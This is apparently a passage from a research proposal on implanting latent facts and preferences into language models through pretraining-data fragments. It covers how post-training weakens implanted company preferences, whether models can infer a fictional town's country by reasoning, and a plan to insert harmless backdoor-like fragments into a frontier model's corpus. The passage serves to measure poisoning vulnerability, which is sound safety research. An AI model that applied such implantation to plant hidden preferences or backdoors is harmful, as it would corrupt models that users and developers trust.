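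Post-training changes the behaviour that users see. In the experiment on company preferences, at the highest share, the smallest model kept 40% of the original effect after ordinary instruction training and the largest kept 14%. Hu and colleagues found instead that larger models retained more of an implanted behaviour. For a latent fact, the experimenter can put the finished models through an open post-training procedure and repeat the measurements, but a frontier developer's procedure may have different effects.

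The predictions so far all concern immediate answers, but current models can also write out long reasoning first. A model that remembers Zelbrin's distances from Delhi and Nairobi could recall them while reasoning and work out the country, even if training never linked the name to Poland. An immediate answer could therefore be a poor guide to what the model can reveal. The test sentences about distances show whether the model remembers them, and a version of the test that allows written reasoning would show whether it can use them to work out the country. Results from small open models are likely to underestimate this ability in frontier models.

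Training methods also differ between developers and change over time. A rule fitted to parameter and token counts is reliable only if the training recipe stays the same. With different recipes, two models with the same counts could need very different numbers of fragments to infer the same fact. Adding each model's loss on a common set of ordinary text to the fit might account for some of the difference, but it would not show whether a more efficient recipe helps a model make better use of a fact that appears only a few thousand times.

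A developer could avoid most of this extrapolation by adding the fragments to a frontier model's pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues made a similar proposal for poisoning, which was to insert harmless backdoors at several rates to measure a model's vulnerability. Eight towns with 16,384 fragments each, plus eight shuffled towns, would total about 16 million tokens, or about one millionth of a 15-trillion-token corpus.
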